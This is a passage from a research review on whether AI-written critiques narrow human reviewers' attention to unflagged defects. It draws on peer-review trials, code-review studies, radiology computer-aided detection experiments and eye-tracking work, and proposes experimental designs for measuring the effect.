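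Raters' attention may narrow even if they see the critique only after finishing an independent search. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) points out that a later AI report can change what reviewers investigate if they know in advance which issues it will check. For example, a rater who expects the critic to check the arithmetic may skip it during the independent search.

### Giving the critique to only one of two reviewers

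The main argument of this paper, which the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in August 2026, is about a journal with two reviewers and one AI assessment of the manuscript. Human reviews are valuable to an editor for what they add to the AI's assessment. If both reviewers read that assessment, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate the same areas and miss the same problems. Gans therefore argues that giving the assessment to only one reviewer can be better than giving it to both or to neither.

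The argument is theoretical, and Gans proposes an experiment for journals without reporting results from one. How well it holds depends largely on the narrowing effect, as the earlier example with 100 defects can show. An unaided rater finds half of everything, while a rater with the critique finds 90% of the 60 flagged defects and 30% of the other 40. If the two raters' misses are independent, the pairs find:

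| Who sees the critique | Flagged defects found | Unflagged defects found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rater | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| One rater | 57 | 26 | 83 |
| Both raters | 59 | 20 | 80 |

Giving the critique to only one of the two raters is best here because giving it to both would catch only about two more flagged defects and miss almost six more unflagged ones. Without narrowing, two raters with the critique would find 89 defects and a mixed pair would find 87. Both pairs would find the same number if narrowing were −10 points. If sharing a critique also makes raters overlook the same unflagged defects, as Gans expects, the mixed pair's advantage would be larger.

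Gans suggests that journals could compare policies without the expense of establishing each manuscript's true quality, by randomly varying who receives the assessment and comparing how much reviewers disagree. For lists of defects, however, disagreement is a poor measure of narrowing. In the example, two unaided raters disagree about 50 defects, meaning that only one of them reports each defect. With the critique, that number falls to 28 if the critique narrows their attention and to 31 if it doesn't. Nearly all of the fall comes from agreement on flagged defects, which occurs in both cases.

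The AI conference ICLR 2025 had already randomised assistance in much this way. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers randomly split papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive AI feedback. Reviewers later changed 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. On average, reviews assigned to receive feedback grew by about 14 words more than those that were not.

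The experiment provides no evidence about narrowing because the AI commented on the reviews, not on the flaws in the papers. It gave feedback an hour after a reviewer had submitted a complete review, and it was not meant to suggest new criticisms. But the same design could be used to study critiques with few changes. Researchers could compare unassisted reviews of the "half" papers with reviews of the "none" papers to check whether a critique given to one reviewer influences another through discussion.

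In the experiment by Thakkar and colleagues, the system posted no feedback on 3,521 of the 22,467 reviews randomly selected to receive it, mostly because it rated them as needing no improvement. The researchers kept these reviews in the feedback group. Removing them would have left that group with the weaker reviews, while the control group still had both weaker and stronger ones. An experiment on critiques should likewise keep items for which the critic has no comments.

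### Critiques upfront or on demand

Instead of withholding a critique, a developer can let raters decide when to ask for help. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) tested this at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed two sets of proposed code changes. An AI assistant gave them a summary and possible problems before they began one set, and answered only when asked during the other. The researchers rotated which changes came with which kind of help.

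They designed the second version partly in response to the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, to keep reviewers from depending on lines the AI had picked out. Participants generally preferred the upfront review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, but some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well. One described something close to narrowing after using the upfront version: "maybe I could miss something else, because I would focus on those improvements." Another expected the tool to reduce missed issues from ten to two.

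These are opinions, and the study can't show which of them is right. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues wanted to learn how developers experienced the tool, so they interviewed the participants and took notes during the sessions. They didn't compare the reviews with a list of defects or include a review without AI. The preference for upfront reviews is therefore no evidence that such reviews leave recall on other defects unharmed.

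Narrowing is also harder to measure with help on demand, because the rater's questions partly determine what the AI points out. A rater who already suspects a bug may ask about it and receive confirmation. The unflagged defects will then tend to be those the rater never suspected, so low recall on them would not be evidence of narrowing. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the defects in advance, for example those missing from a stored upfront critique. Three randomly assigned groups would then look for the same defects, one with the upfront critique, one with help on demand and one with no AI.

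### Newer randomised trials

NeurIPS, another AI conference, has designed a trial for 2026 that includes the unaided condition missing at WirelessCar. For each paper, the trial randomly assigns a consenting reviewer to work without AI, with a language model and little guidance, or with a model and a more structured procedure. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, judge the reviews without knowing which condition produced them, and the organisers log all interactions with the model. No results seem to be available yet.

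The same reviewer can have AI help on one paper and not on the next, so carry-over is possible. The area chairs' assessments also don't measure recall, because a review can be clear, detailed and convincing but omit a serious flaw, and an area chair who hasn't studied the paper closely may not notice. Studying narrowing would require listing the flaws in at least some of the papers and using the logs to see which of those flaws the model had mentioned.

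Reviewers in the unaided condition may also use their own AI tools. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of ICLR reviewers used language models to help draft their reviews in 2024, and the share is probably higher now. If a tenth of the unaided group searched as narrowly as the assisted group, a true effect of −15 points would appear as −13.5.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a smaller trial with more careful timing. In this planned pilot, 50 students first submit an independent review that they can't change. The researchers then randomly assign them to receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same amount of time, and plan to count the major issues students detect and the false concerns they raise. Equal time is a useful control because students will find new issues on a second look even without feedback.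 But because every student searches unaided first, the trial will measure how feedback affects the second search, not what happens when a critique is available from the start.

### Withholding critiques in a working pipeline

An AI developer that already shows critiques to its raters can withhold them on a small random share of ordinary items. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a comparable trial at Meta, which randomised whether engineers saw AI-written fixes for problems that a code reviewer had raised. Reviewers who saw the fixes took longer because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the fixes only to the code's author and collapsed them for the reviewer. The trial tested for longer reviews rather than missed defects, but it shows that a company can randomise assistance during real work.

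Even a very large deployment can't show whether critiques narrow reviewers' attention unless they are withheld from a random share of cases. At the AAAI-26 conference, all 22,977 main-track papers in full review received an AI review, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a survey with 5,834 responses, in which respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on several criteria, but the survey can't establish whether the AI reviews changed what human reviewers noticed. Withholding them from a random 5% of the papers would have provided about 1,150 papers for comparison.

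Withholding critiques would usually lower label quality only slightly. In the example with 100 defects, raters find 66% of the defects with a critique and 50% without. Withholding critiques on 5% of items lowers average recall by 0.05 × 16, or 0.8 points, to 65.2%. The loss is concentrated in those items, though, so a developer may want a second rater to evaluate them with the critique before using the labels. Asking the first rater to revise would be cheaper, but if raters learn that a critique always follows, they may search less beforehand.

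Withholding critiques can also shift the scores. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, translators who saw highlights gave undamaged translations lower scores than other raters who saw none. If raters compare two answers to the same question, the developer should withhold both critiques or neither, because an answer shown without its critique may look better than it is. If raters score answers one at a time, the developer can record which ones had no critique and correct for the average difference between scores given with and without critiques before training on the scores.

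Identifying the defects in the items will probably be a bigger burden than the weaker labels that come from withholding critiques. The critic still has to run on items whose critiques are withheld, and separate readers have to list the defects in those items and in a random sample of the others. If checking all the items with withheld critiques is too much work, the developer can have readers check a random subset of them.

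Deleting single comments lowers label quality even less. The developer can delete any comment at random, have an adjudicator decide later whether it was correct, and include only the correct ones in the analysis. The adjudicator shouldn't know whether the rater found the defect. Once the rater has submitted the evaluation, the developer can add a confirmed defect back to the record, so the final list of defects loses little. An overall score may still need correcting, since the rater gave it without seeing that comment.

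Carry-over is hardest to avoid in a working pipeline, because most raters will have used critiques for months before any are withheld. Withholding them then measures how well these raters now search without critiques, which may be worse than how well they searched before they had them. To estimate that earlier performance, the developer could withhold critiques from a random half of its new recruits during their first weeks and give both halves the same items.

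## Experiments on cued visual search

Radiologists used something like an AI critique long before language models existed. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scans a medical image and marks areas that may contain a lesion, an abnormality such as a tumour. Researchers call each mark a cue. A lesion with a cue corresponds to a flagged defect, and a lesion that the software missed to an unflagged one.

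Some experiments vary whether the cue is correct, wrong or missing. In others, which usually involve no software, the experimenter adds an extra lesion to an image and tests whether readers still find the one that was already there.

### Correct, wrong and missing cues

*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) describes an early experiment that counted only the lesions outside the cued areas. One radiologist read 120 mammograms containing 95 verified lesions, once without cues and in four cued versions. The cues marked either 50% or 90% of the lesions and an average of either 0.5 or 2 healthy places per image. In the cued versions, the radiologist ignored the marked areas and reported only what looked suspicious elsewhere.

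Without cues, the radiologist found 76% of lesions. With cues, the radiologist found between 43% and 60% of the uncued lesions, and fewer when there were more false cues. If the 76% applies to the same lesions, the narrowing effect would be between −16 and −33 points. But if it covers all 95 lesions and the uncued ones were harder to find, the cues did not cause all of the drop. The radiologist didn't have to evaluate the marked areas, so the work of checking cues does not easily explain the drop.

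Poller and colleagues warn that a weak cueing system could make a radiologist worse overall. Suppose a radiologist finds 76% of lesions unaided and the software cues half the lesions. Detection can rise by at most 24 percentage points on the cued half, so a loss of more than 24 points on the other half lowers the total.

One radiologist can't represent the profession, but studies with more participants suggest the same effect. According to *The message matters* (2024), earlier experiments found that people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software at all, which is a negative narrowing effect.

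Many of these experiments use participants with no medical training because few radiologists have the time to take part, according to Kunar (2022) in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms typically show a cancer, and reproducing this rarity takes thousands of images per person. The rarity matters because people miss more targets when there are few to find. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

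### When the cues appear

Kunar tested whether showing cues later would reduce the harm they do. The participants were two groups of 20 people from the University of Warwick's participant pool, with an average age of about 19 and no previous training in reading mammograms. They learned to recognise cancers from examples, then judged 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions, pressing one key for "cancer" and another for "no cancer".

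In each condition, 100 of the images contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted into a healthy mammogram. The cue marked the cancer correctly in 60 of these and pointed to the wrong place in 20. The other 20 had no cue. Cues also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy images.

The first experiment compared cues that appeared with the image to cues that participants could request after giving an answer. In the second, the cues appeared either with the image or automatically after the participant's first answer. Participants who saw the cues later could change their answer.

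| Outcome | Exp. 1: cues at once | Exp. 1: cues on request | Exp. 2: cues at once | Exp. 2: cues after own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed overall | 26% | 32% | 29% | 21% |
| Missed with a correct cue | fewer | more | 6% | 11% |
| Missed with a cue in the wrong place | similar | similar | more | fewer |
| Missed with no cue | similar | similar | similar | similar |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% | similar | similar |

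"Similar" means that the difference between the two conditions of that experiment was not statistically significant.

When participants in the first experiment had to request the cues, they did so for only 34% of images, which probably explains why they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms in that condition. When they did request the cues, they missed about as many cancers as when the cues appeared at once. Raters may likewise seldom ask for critiques that are offered on demand.

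The second experiment is a better test of timing because participants saw every cue in both conditions. Delaying the cues lowered total misses from 29% to 21%, even though participants missed more of the correctly cued cancers. These averages imply that they missed between 40% and 64% of the other cancers when cues appeared immediately, and between 26% and 36% when cues were delayed. The exact rates depend on whether the totals weight the three kinds of image equally or every image equally.

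Delaying the cue clearly improved performance on images where the cue was in the wrong place. Timing made no significant difference on cancers with no cue. The delay may therefore have protected participants from misleading cues without improving their search of uncued images.

Even the improvement on wrongly cued images is open to doubt. Participants did not have to show where the cancer was, so anyone who mistook the falsely marked area for a cancer got credit for finding the real one. Participants took an average of 1,253 milliseconds to give their first answer but only 519 for their second, and Kunar suggests that they trusted the software to have spotted something they had missed instead of searching again. However, participants raised no more false alarms on wrongly cued healthy images when the cues came later, which counts against this explanation. Kunar recommends asking participants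 to click on the cancer in future experiments.

Neither experiment can measure the narrowing effect, because participants never read a set of images without the prospect of cues. The second experiment's delayed condition comes close, since participants gave a first answer before seeing a cue. But Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image on a first pass before using software than they did when they had no software. First answers could therefore understate what people would find unaided.

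Warnings seem to help only partly. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), strong warnings about the software's mistakes reduced some of the errors that wrong cues caused, but participants still relied too much on the cues in every experiment.

### Lesions that the software missed

A study with doctors can contain half of the comparison needed to detect the narrowing effect, even if it does not report that half. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* (Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022), 12 doctors read 200 chest X-rays without cues and then with them. The software marked 52 of the 65 lesions in the X-rays.

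With 12 doctors and 65 lesions, there were 780 chances to find a lesion. Before seeing the cues, the doctors took 561 of them and missed 219. In 117 of those 219 misses, the lesion was one that the software marked. From these figures, unaided recall works out as follows:

| Lesions | Chances to find one | Found unaided | Unaided recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 624 | 507 | 81% |
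| Not marked by the software | 156 | 54 | 35% |

The 46-point gap existed before any doctor saw a cue, because the doctors and the software had trouble with the same lesions. The software found 93% of the distinct lesions but only 50% of the obscure ones. An analyst with data only from doctors using the software could easily mistake this gap for attention narrowing.

Of the 13 lesions that the software missed, 12 were found by at least one doctor working unaided. Toda and colleagues warn that doctors who see the cues from the start might overlook such lesions, but they did not test this. A study could test it by giving a second group of similar doctors the cues from the start. If that group's recall on the 13 lesions were well below 35%, that would be evidence of attention narrowing.

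*Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* (2021) includes a case in which a physician withdrew a correct finding because the software had not marked it. This lowers recall on unflagged defects even though the physician searched no less carefully. Experimenters who show critiques after an independent search should therefore count withdrawn findings separately.

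The British breast screening study by Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, is much larger but has no unaided baseline. Eight experienced readers used CAD to read about 10,000 mammograms from 1996 and chose which women to call back for tests. They chose 82% of the women whose cancer had a correct cue and 15% of the other women with cancer.

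Much of this difference is probably due to how visible the cancers were. The software correctly marked 94% of the cancers that doctors had found at the original screening but only 17% of those diagnosed later, some of which may not have been visible in 1996. Gilbert and colleagues take the 15% as a sign that the lack of a correct cue did not mislead readers. But the study had no group that read the same mammograms without the software, so the 15% can't support that conclusion or its opposite.

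Their figures also suggest that false cues prompted some of the correct decisions. Readers called back 21 of the 85 women (25%) whose only cues were in the wrong place, compared with 8 of the 108 (7%) who had no cue. In some of the 21 cases, the reader may have responded to the false cue and never noticed the cancer. Alternatively, mammograms with more unusual features may attract both cues and callbacks. Similarly, when raters use critiques, a low overall score for an answer is poor evidence that the rater found a particular defect in it.

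### Adding a lesion to the image

Most of these experiments use images with at most one lesion, whereas a critique typically flags some defects in a document and misses others. Research on satisfaction of search is closer to the critique case. The name comes from the 1960s, when researchers thought that radiologists who found one abnormality felt satisfied and stopped looking. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, report that missing further abnormalities after finding one can account for up to a third of certain radiological reading errors.

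According to Hollingworth and colleagues, Berbaum and colleagues showed in 1990 that readers find many of these missed abnormalities when nothing else is wrong with the image. In a study published in 1991, Berbaum's group used chest X-rays that each contained a real abnormality and added a more conspicuous artificial nodule to half of them. Readers missed more of the real abnormalities when the nodule was there. This effect is calculated in the same way as the narrowing effect, with the nodule in place of the critique.

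A more recent experiment used computer-generated breasts, so researchers could remove a lesion without changing anything else. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, made 15 images with two lesions each, and two copies of each image with only one of the lesions. They recruited 34 people with experience of breast imaging, mostly radiologists and trainees, and 42 students. Participants found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone. After finding one lesion in an image with two, they found the second 29.6% of the time. The drop was about the same for experts and novices.

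The 22.6-point drop probably overstates the effect because, as in the studies that Becker and colleagues criticised, the calculation leaves out lesions that participants found first. Matching the images removes differences in the background but not this selection. Hollingworth and colleagues use a formula by Becker and colleagues for the rate to expect if finding one target does not affect the search for another:

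expected rate = p × q ÷ (p × q + 1 − p)

Here p is how often people find the target when it is alone, and q is how often they find the other target first when they find both. If every lesion in the virtual mammograms were equally easy to find, p would be 0.522 and q would be 0.5. The expected rate would be 0.261 ÷ 0.739, or about 35%, which leaves a true drop of only 6 points. But some lesions are always easier to find than others, which makes the selection matter less, so the true drop is probably between 6 and 23 points.

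Critique experiments can avoid this problem because the experimenter knows which defects the critique flagged, and so does not need to select cases by what the rater found first.

### The evidence on early stopping

Researchers disagree about whether people miss the second lesion because they stop searching too soon. Berbaum's group tested this in the experiment with added nodules. Readers spent as long on X-rays with the extra nodule as on those without it, which suggested that they hadn't stopped early.

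Later studies gave conflicting results. In 1995, Samuel and colleagues gave radiologists up to 30 seconds per chest X-ray and found that the radiologists spent less time on images with two abnormalities. But Adamo and colleagues point out in their review that the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, which makes the result hard to interpret. A 2013 study by Berbaum's group used CT scans, which show the chest as a series of slices. When the researchers added a nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the rest, so total reading time did not change significantly.

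Hollingworth and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to separate searching from reporting. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, some easy to see and some hard. A scene could contain an easy face, a hard face, both or neither. Participants clicked on each face they found, answered questions about it and resumed the search until they decided to stop. The researchers subtracted the time spent answering questions.

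Sixty people with no radiological training found the hard face in 58.3% of scenes when it was alone and in 48.1% when there was also an easy face. This comparison includes every scene, so the order in which people found the faces cannot bias it. The researchers then compared two kinds of scene in which people had missed the hard face:

| Scene | Time spent searching | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Hard face alone, missed | 16.5 seconds | 16.9 seconds |
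| Easy face found, hard face missed | 12.8 seconds | 16.9 seconds |

People searched for almost four seconds less when they had found an easy face, but the total times were nearly identical because reporting that face took about as long as the search time they saved. Earlier studies that measured only total time could have missed early stopping for the same reason.

Participants who stopped searching sooner after finding an easy face tended to have a larger drop in detection of the hard face when an easy one was present (r = −0.32). In another experiment, with 18 radiologists, the drop was larger, from 68.5% to 50.0%. The radiologists also spent less time on a scene when they found the easy face and missed the hard one (21 seconds) than when they missed a hard face on its own (32 seconds).

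This is good evidence that early stopping contributes to the misses, at least in this task, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause. Participants weren't randomly assigned to search for longer, and those who chose to may differ in other ways.

Some of the early stopping may also have been sensible. In the larger experiment, a hard face appeared in a third of the scenes with an easy face and in half of the scenes without one. A participant who noticed this had less reason to keep searching after finding an easy face. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment by Stothart and Brockmole in which people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first. Raters with a critique may similarly decide how long to search by guessing how many defects the critic missed.

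Two other explanations also have support. Finding a target may prepare people to look for similar ones, so that they overlook different ones. A found target may also continue to occupy attention and memory. In experiments that the same review describes, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen after they had found it, which early stopping can't easily explain. The explanations are compatible with each other.

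### From images to written critiques

The labelers in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues took as long with a critique as without one, but raters who do so may still search less. If reading and judging the comments takes two minutes and saves half a minute of writing, raters whose total time is unchanged search for 1.5 minutes less. An experimenter therefore needs to time the work on comments separately from the rest of the review.

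The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over from images to text. A cue on an X-ray marks a place, and the reader can check it at a glance. A written comment also gives a reason, which the rater has to understand and compare with the document. That takes longer and leaves less time to look for other defects, but the reason can also help the rater find more defects of the same kind.

In the virtual mammogram study, novices who had found one lesion found a second of the same type 36.7% of the time and one of a different type 18.9% of the time. Experienced readers did equally well on both (29.4% and 29.8%). Programmers in the experiment by Spadini and colleagues also became much better at finding a bug similar to the missing check described in a review comment. A comment that explains what is wrong may be a stronger reminder than a mark on an image, though no experiment described here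 compares the two. One could randomly give raters either the full comments or only highlights on the same passages, and compare their recall on unflagged defects.

In satisfaction-of-search experiments, people usually find the first lesion themselves. Raters given a critique did not find the flagged defects themselves, so they may not feel the same satisfaction. But they may assume that the critic searched the whole document, while an obvious nodule does not suggest that anyone has searched the rest of the image. Computer prompts are closer to a critique in this respect, and readers who had them in Berbaum and Caldwell's study seemed stricter about reporting other abnormalities.

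The comparison is also limited by a difference in how often targets appear. Kunar describes experiments by Drew and colleagues in which people searched for a T among Ls, and wrong cues did more harm when the T was rare. Raters who find defects in most answers may be less inclined to trust an unmarked passage than radiologists who see hundreds of healthy images in a row. As models improve and defects become rarer, the evidence from radiology may become more relevant.

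People mostly read text from beginning to end, whereas they can search an image in any order, so the positions of missed defects in a text can help test why raters miss them. If raters stop early, they should mainly miss unflagged defects near the end of the document. If comments take up attention and memory, raters should miss the most unflagged defects just after the passages the comments refer to. Unaided raters also get tired towards the end, so the experimenter has to compare aided and unaided raters at each position. This test would not work well for raters who jump from one quoted passage to the next, as many probably do with code.

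The finding about disappearing targets suggests that the interface could collapse each comment once the rater has accepted or rejected it. The comment would then take up less of the rater's attention, but the rater would lose a reminder of what to look for elsewhere. An experimenter could find out which effect matters more by collapsing the comments for a random half of the raters and measuring recall separately on unflagged defects that resemble the flagged ones and on those that don't.

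## Eye tracking, activity logs and records from working review systems

A drop in recall shows that raters missed more defects, but not how they missed them. A rater may have skipped the passage, skimmed it, or read it carefully and decided that nothing was wrong. Eye tracking can partly separate these cases, and logs of what raters do on screen are a cheaper substitute. Records from companies and hospitals that already use AI critics or detection software are another source of evidence, although few of these organizations set out to measure narrowing.

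### Three ways to miss a defect

The usual way to classify misses comes from an early study by Kundel and Nodine, which Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) describe in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, then sorted the missed nodules by how long the radiologist had looked within 2.8 degrees of them (about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away).

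| Type of miss | Where the radiologist looked | Share of misses | What an increase with a critique would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never near the nodule | about 30% | Raters skip unflagged content |
| Recognition error | Near it for less than 600 milliseconds | about 25% | Raters skim unflagged content |
| Decision error | Near it for more than 600 milliseconds | about 45% | Raters look, but dismiss what they see |

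An increase in search errors on unflagged defects would be the clearest evidence of narrowing. An increase in recognition errors would be weaker evidence, because a brief look can be enough to recognize an easy defect. Decision errors are the hardest to interpret. If a rater notices something odd but drops it because the critic didn't mention it, the critique caused the miss, but the rater may have searched as carefully as ever. Many of the misses in Berbaum's experiment with added nodules were probably decision errors, since readers looked at the missed abnormalities for more than seven seconds on average.

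The experimenter should compare the number of misses of each type, not each type's share of the total. Suppose 20 raters each have 10 unflagged defects to find, for a total of 200 possible misses. Without a critique, they miss 100, with 30 search errors, 25 recognition errors and 45 decision errors. With a critique, they miss 130, and all 30 extra misses are search errors. The share of decision errors falls from 45% to 35%, although their number is still 45.

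The 600-millisecond rule doesn't transfer directly to text. At an ordinary reading speed, a 20-word sentence takes about five seconds, so anyone who reads it once has looked at it far longer than the limit. An experimenter could measure how long unaided raters look at a passage when they find its defect, and use that to set the limit. Even for X-rays, the rule was partly a convention, since a follow-up study found that looking for longer than 300 milliseconds did not improve recognition.

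Some defects also have no single place to look at. A missing safety check leaves the rater nothing to look at. If two paragraphs contradict each other, the rater has to look at both, so the experimenter would need to count how often the rater's gaze moves between them.

### Where radiologists look when software marks the image

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*) used eye tracking in a small experiment with three radiologists. The radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which contained a single nodule or mass. The researchers drew a box around the lesion in 96 of these, drew one in the wrong place in 12, and drew none in the other 12. They also drew a box on 12 of the 60 healthy images. The radiologists thought the boxes came from an AI system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which were the boxes' actual rates.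 At least two weeks later, they read the same images without boxes.

On the 96 correctly marked images, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with the box and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They took 4.9 seconds longer in total, which leaves about 3.6 extra seconds outside the lesion area. Their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. At face value, these figures suggest that the boxes made radiologists look more widely.

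All three radiologists read the images with boxes first, so practice alone may have made them faster the second time. Matsumoto and colleagues also restricted their main gaze analysis to correctly marked images, each of which had only one lesion. Narrowing would affect lesions without a box, so the gaze results do not test for it.

Matsumoto and colleagues' accuracy figures show a narrowing effect when lesions on images with no box are compared with lesions on images with a misplaced box. The paper reports accuracy separately for the 12 lesions on images with no box, and its overall sensitivity figures imply the results for the 12 on images with a misplaced box.

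| Radiologist | Unmarked lesions found, with boxes in use | Same lesions found, without boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| 2 | 2 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| 3 | 13 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| All | 32 of 72 (44%) | 41 of 72 (57%) |

The overall effect is −12.5 percentage points, but it comes entirely from the second radiologist, whose recall on unmarked lesions fell by 58 points. The other two found slightly more of these lesions when boxes were in use. With only three readers, the average is weak evidence about radiologists in general. The results do suggest that a study could find a moderate average effect when most raters are unharmed and a few have almost stopped contributing anything of their own.

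On correctly marked images, the second radiologist's gaze covered more of the lungs with boxes than without (a median of 53% against 47%), so wider coverage on those images did not mean good recall on unmarked lesions. In the session with boxes, this radiologist raised one false alarm on the 48 healthy images that had no box, compared with 17 on the same images in the session without boxes. The radiologist may have looked less carefully when there was no box, or may have looked just as carefully but chosen not to report anything the software had not marked. Gaze data from the images with unmarked lesions could help distinguish these explanations.

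Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support looked longer at lesions and covered less of the breast, but were more accurate. Coverage can evidently rise or fall, and a change in either direction does not show what happened to recall.

### Code labelled as AI-written

The closest eye-tracking study of text is *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, the June 2026 experiment in which developers reviewed programs with planted faults. Its 32 participants from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People wrote all the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as written by a fictional AI tool.

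Developers looked at a segment longer when it had the label, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between pauses did not change noticeably. Researchers use this distance as a rough measure of thoroughness, because short jumps usually mean close reading and long ones scanning or skipping. The developers therefore seem to have read labelled code much as they read other code, but for longer.

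A label tells the reviewer who supposedly wrote the code, while a critique tells them what is wrong with it. Developers who see a critique might assume that someone has checked every line without a comment, but a function without a label gives them no reason to assume this. The label in this experiment also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 developers used it in their review. They may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt.

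The experiment does support the claim that marking a passage can draw attention to it. To show narrowing, it would also have to show that the extra time reduced the time developers spent on the other code. Each file appeared with labels for some developers and without labels for others, so an analyst could test this by comparing how long the two groups looked at the parts that were never labeled. The study did not score fault detection, however, so it could not link any difference to recall.

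### Scrolling, time and edits

Eye trackers need special equipment and usually a laboratory, so they suit small studies. An ordinary web interface can record which lines are on the screen, how long they stay there, when the rater opens a comment, and where and when the rater edits. An experimenter can collect these logs from hundreds of raters at almost no extra cost.

The simplest measure is how long each unflagged passage stays on screen, compared between raters with and without the critique. This is imprecise because 40 lines may be visible while the rater reads only three of them or is away from the screen. Showing one function or paragraph at a time gives more exact times, but it makes skipping more deliberate and could change how people read. Both groups should then use the same restricted display, and the size of any effect may differ on an ordinary display.

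The location of an edit is easier to record but shows less. Tufano and colleagues used a measure of this kind when they counted the lines that reviewers commented on. An edit shows that a rater did something at that line, but a line without edits may have been read carefully or not at all. The order and timing of edits add some information. If a rater works through six comments and submits ten seconds after accepting the last, they had no time for a separate search at the end. They could still have searched earlier, so the log has to cover the whole session.

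In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024) had dentists inspect X-rays for tooth decay, sometimes with AI marks that the dentists could switch on and off. On average, dentists first switched on the marks 44% of the way through an inspection and kept them on for 24% of the viewing time. An experimenter with a similar log of when each rater viewed a critique could separate what the rater found before seeing it from what the rater added or withdrew afterwards.

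The dentists spent a median of 109 seconds on an image with AI available and 87 seconds without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. They looked at the controls and lists around the image for 5.5 seconds with AI and 2.3 seconds without. Time spent looking at the X-ray itself did not fall (54 seconds with AI, 49 without). Castner and colleagues were studying the software's usability and did not analyse whether dentists found more decay, so these times can't show whether anyone missed something as a result.

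Less time on unflagged text need not mean lower recall. The last minute spent on a passage usually finds less than the first. Suppose the chance of finding a defect after t minutes on its passage is

chance of finding it = 60% × (1 − e^(−t))

A rater who spends three minutes instead of four finds it 57% of the time instead of 59%, but a rater who goes from one minute to half a minute drops from 38% to 24%. A log that shows less time on unflagged text could therefore indicate almost no harm or a serious loss, depending on how much time the rater had been spending before.

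A critique can also save time without reducing scrutiny, for instance by explaining how a function works so the rater doesn't have to work it out. Recall can fall even if the rater spends just as long on the remaining code. After reading three comments about rounding, for example, a rater may check the rest only for rounding errors.

An experimenter could test whether assisted raters recall less of the unflagged passages because they spend less time on them by randomly requiring half of these raters to keep each unflagged passage open for as long as unaided raters typically do. If this group's recall returns to the unaided level, shorter reading was probably the cause. If it doesn't, either there was another cause or the raters waited without reading. Comparing fast and slow assisted raters in the logs is a weaker test because people who choose to read slowly may be more careful in other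 ways.

### What deployed critics leave out

Working review systems provide far more data than experiments do, mostly about what critics miss. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 2,870 proposed changes to instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a particular software project. They classified the comments that people and AI reviewers had made on these changes.

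In 139 cases, a person and an AI reviewer had both reviewed a change that included an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of these (78%), the person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI had missed. The researchers also ran three AI review agents on 446 changes for which people had raised 1,912 concerns. Each agent raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns, and together they raised 6.9%. They did especially badly on questions such as whether a rule should exist.

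These percentages probably understate the agents' coverage of all the defects in the files, because the list contains only concerns that people raised and so omits real defects that only an agent found. The figures also depend on the task. In a separate benchmark of ordinary code, described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the best agent named 71.9% of known bugs in its first five comments. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had found before the code was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered later. The bugs that human reviewers missed were apparently harder for the AI too, which is worrying if raters are supposed to catch what the critic misses.

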